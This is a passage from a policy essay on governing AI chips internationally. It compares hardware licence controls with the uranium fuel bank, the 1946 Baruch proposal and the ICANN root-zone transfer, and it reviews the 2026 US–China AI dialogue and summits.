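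The buyer must also accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities and be in good standing with the inspectors. India in 1980 would not have qualified. The bank protects countries from a supplier's arbitrary decision, but it offers little to countries whose conduct is in dispute, which are the most likely to be cut off. It also supplies uranium rather than finished fuel rods, so the buyer still needs a manufacturer willing to make the rods.

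Governments wanted the bank partly to discourage new enrichment plants, and many developing countries had feared losing the right to build them. The bank's rules let users keep that right, but Brazil, Argentina and South Africa were still among six board members that abstained from the vote.

No government is known to have given up enrichment because of the bank. Brazil and Iran both continued enriching. Iranian officials often recall that their country bought a share in a French-based enrichment venture in the 1970s and never received its uranium after the revolution. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a country forgoing enrichment, but it made that promise in a 2009 agreement with Washington, a year before the IAEA's board approved the bank. In return, it got American nuclear cooperation and a clause that lets it seek new terms if a neighbour gets better ones.

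Even so, most countries with power reactors buy enriched fuel rather than make it. Around 30 countries run power reactors, and only about a dozen enrich uranium. The others had been buying fuel for decades before the bank opened, because several suppliers compete to sell it and a small enrichment plant would cost far more. Competition among suppliers seems to have led many more countries to forgo enrichment than any emergency reserve has. Chip buyers do not yet have a comparable choice of suppliers. The record is also a discouraging precedent for a bargain that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest, in which states get subsidised access to advanced models in exchange for not developing their own.

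A chip equivalent of the uranium fuel bank could hold licence renewals. Signers would deposit them in advance with a neutral body, which would release them if a signer refused to renew for reasons outside the treaty. This would cost almost nothing compared with 90 tonnes of uranium. But the renewals would have to match the firmware on the chips at the time of release, and a signer could make them useless by changing the firmware's rules for accepting them. The treaty would also need an agreed test of which refusals were legitimate, and India and the United States never agreed on one in their dispute over Tarapur.

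### From one state's controls to shared ones

So far, the United States and its companies have taken all the steps towards governed chips. Ansari quotes a description of American chip export controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", and notes a proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The hope is that many states could later share the controls that one state starts.

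The most famous attempt at such a transfer failed. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed an international authority over atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. A state that held all the signing keys for chips would face a similar disagreement, because it would want to keep the keys until it trusted the new system, but its rival would not trust that system while the state still held them.

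The internet offers a more encouraging precedent. Until October 2016 the US Commerce Department approved changes to the root zone, the master list that tells computers where to find domains such as .uk and .cn. It handed this role to ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, after years of foreign complaints, which Edward Snowden's disclosures had intensified. At least three of seven trusted volunteers from around the world must help to unlock the cryptographic key that protects the list, although they do not decide what the key signs. In March 2022 ICANN refused a Ukrainian request to remove Russia's domains.

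That transfer took 18 years from ICANN's founding, even though it was relatively easy. The US government is not known to have ever used the root zone to cut off a country, and it gave up little by promising not to. ICANN remains subject to American law. Authority over chip updates would be much harder to hand over once a government had used it to win concessions or come to rely on it against smugglers.

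The hardware would be another obstacle, because an update can change the list of signers but cannot remove suspicion about how the first owner designed the chip. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial security features are usually designed to stop attackers weaker than a foreign state, and that companies cut testing short to beat competitors to market. They suggest that an international body could quickly adopt an interim standard based on existing technology and later replace it with a jointly developed design. Sharing control would then mean replacing chips as well as keys, which would probably take years.

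The time left to reach an agreement may be short. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and that the period in which a few companies make all the advanced chips is ending. Using the controls for coercion would shorten that period further, because each episode would give other countries a reason to make their own chips. If one state introduces the controls alone, a later agreement may still be possible, but that state's conduct in the meantime matters at least as much as its technology.

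### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Washington and Beijing are still a long way from any such arrangement. When Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced slightly more. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue, with a meeting due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no limit on AI development and no inspections.

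The channel might help prevent a panic, but its purpose is still vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the model's terms, he seems to put a high value on winning.

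Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways to test advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help a verification-based agreement, because states cannot check compliance with a safety rule until they agree on how to measure safety.

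Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that they agreed to set minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The most specific result is Bessent's statement, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Compliance would be very difficult to verify, since a human who approves every machine recommendation without reading it is still involved.

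Neither side is reported to have proposed any rule that chips would enforce, so the talks do not show whether update control deters agreement. The two countries' disagreement over chips grew. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unresolved issue is tariffs.
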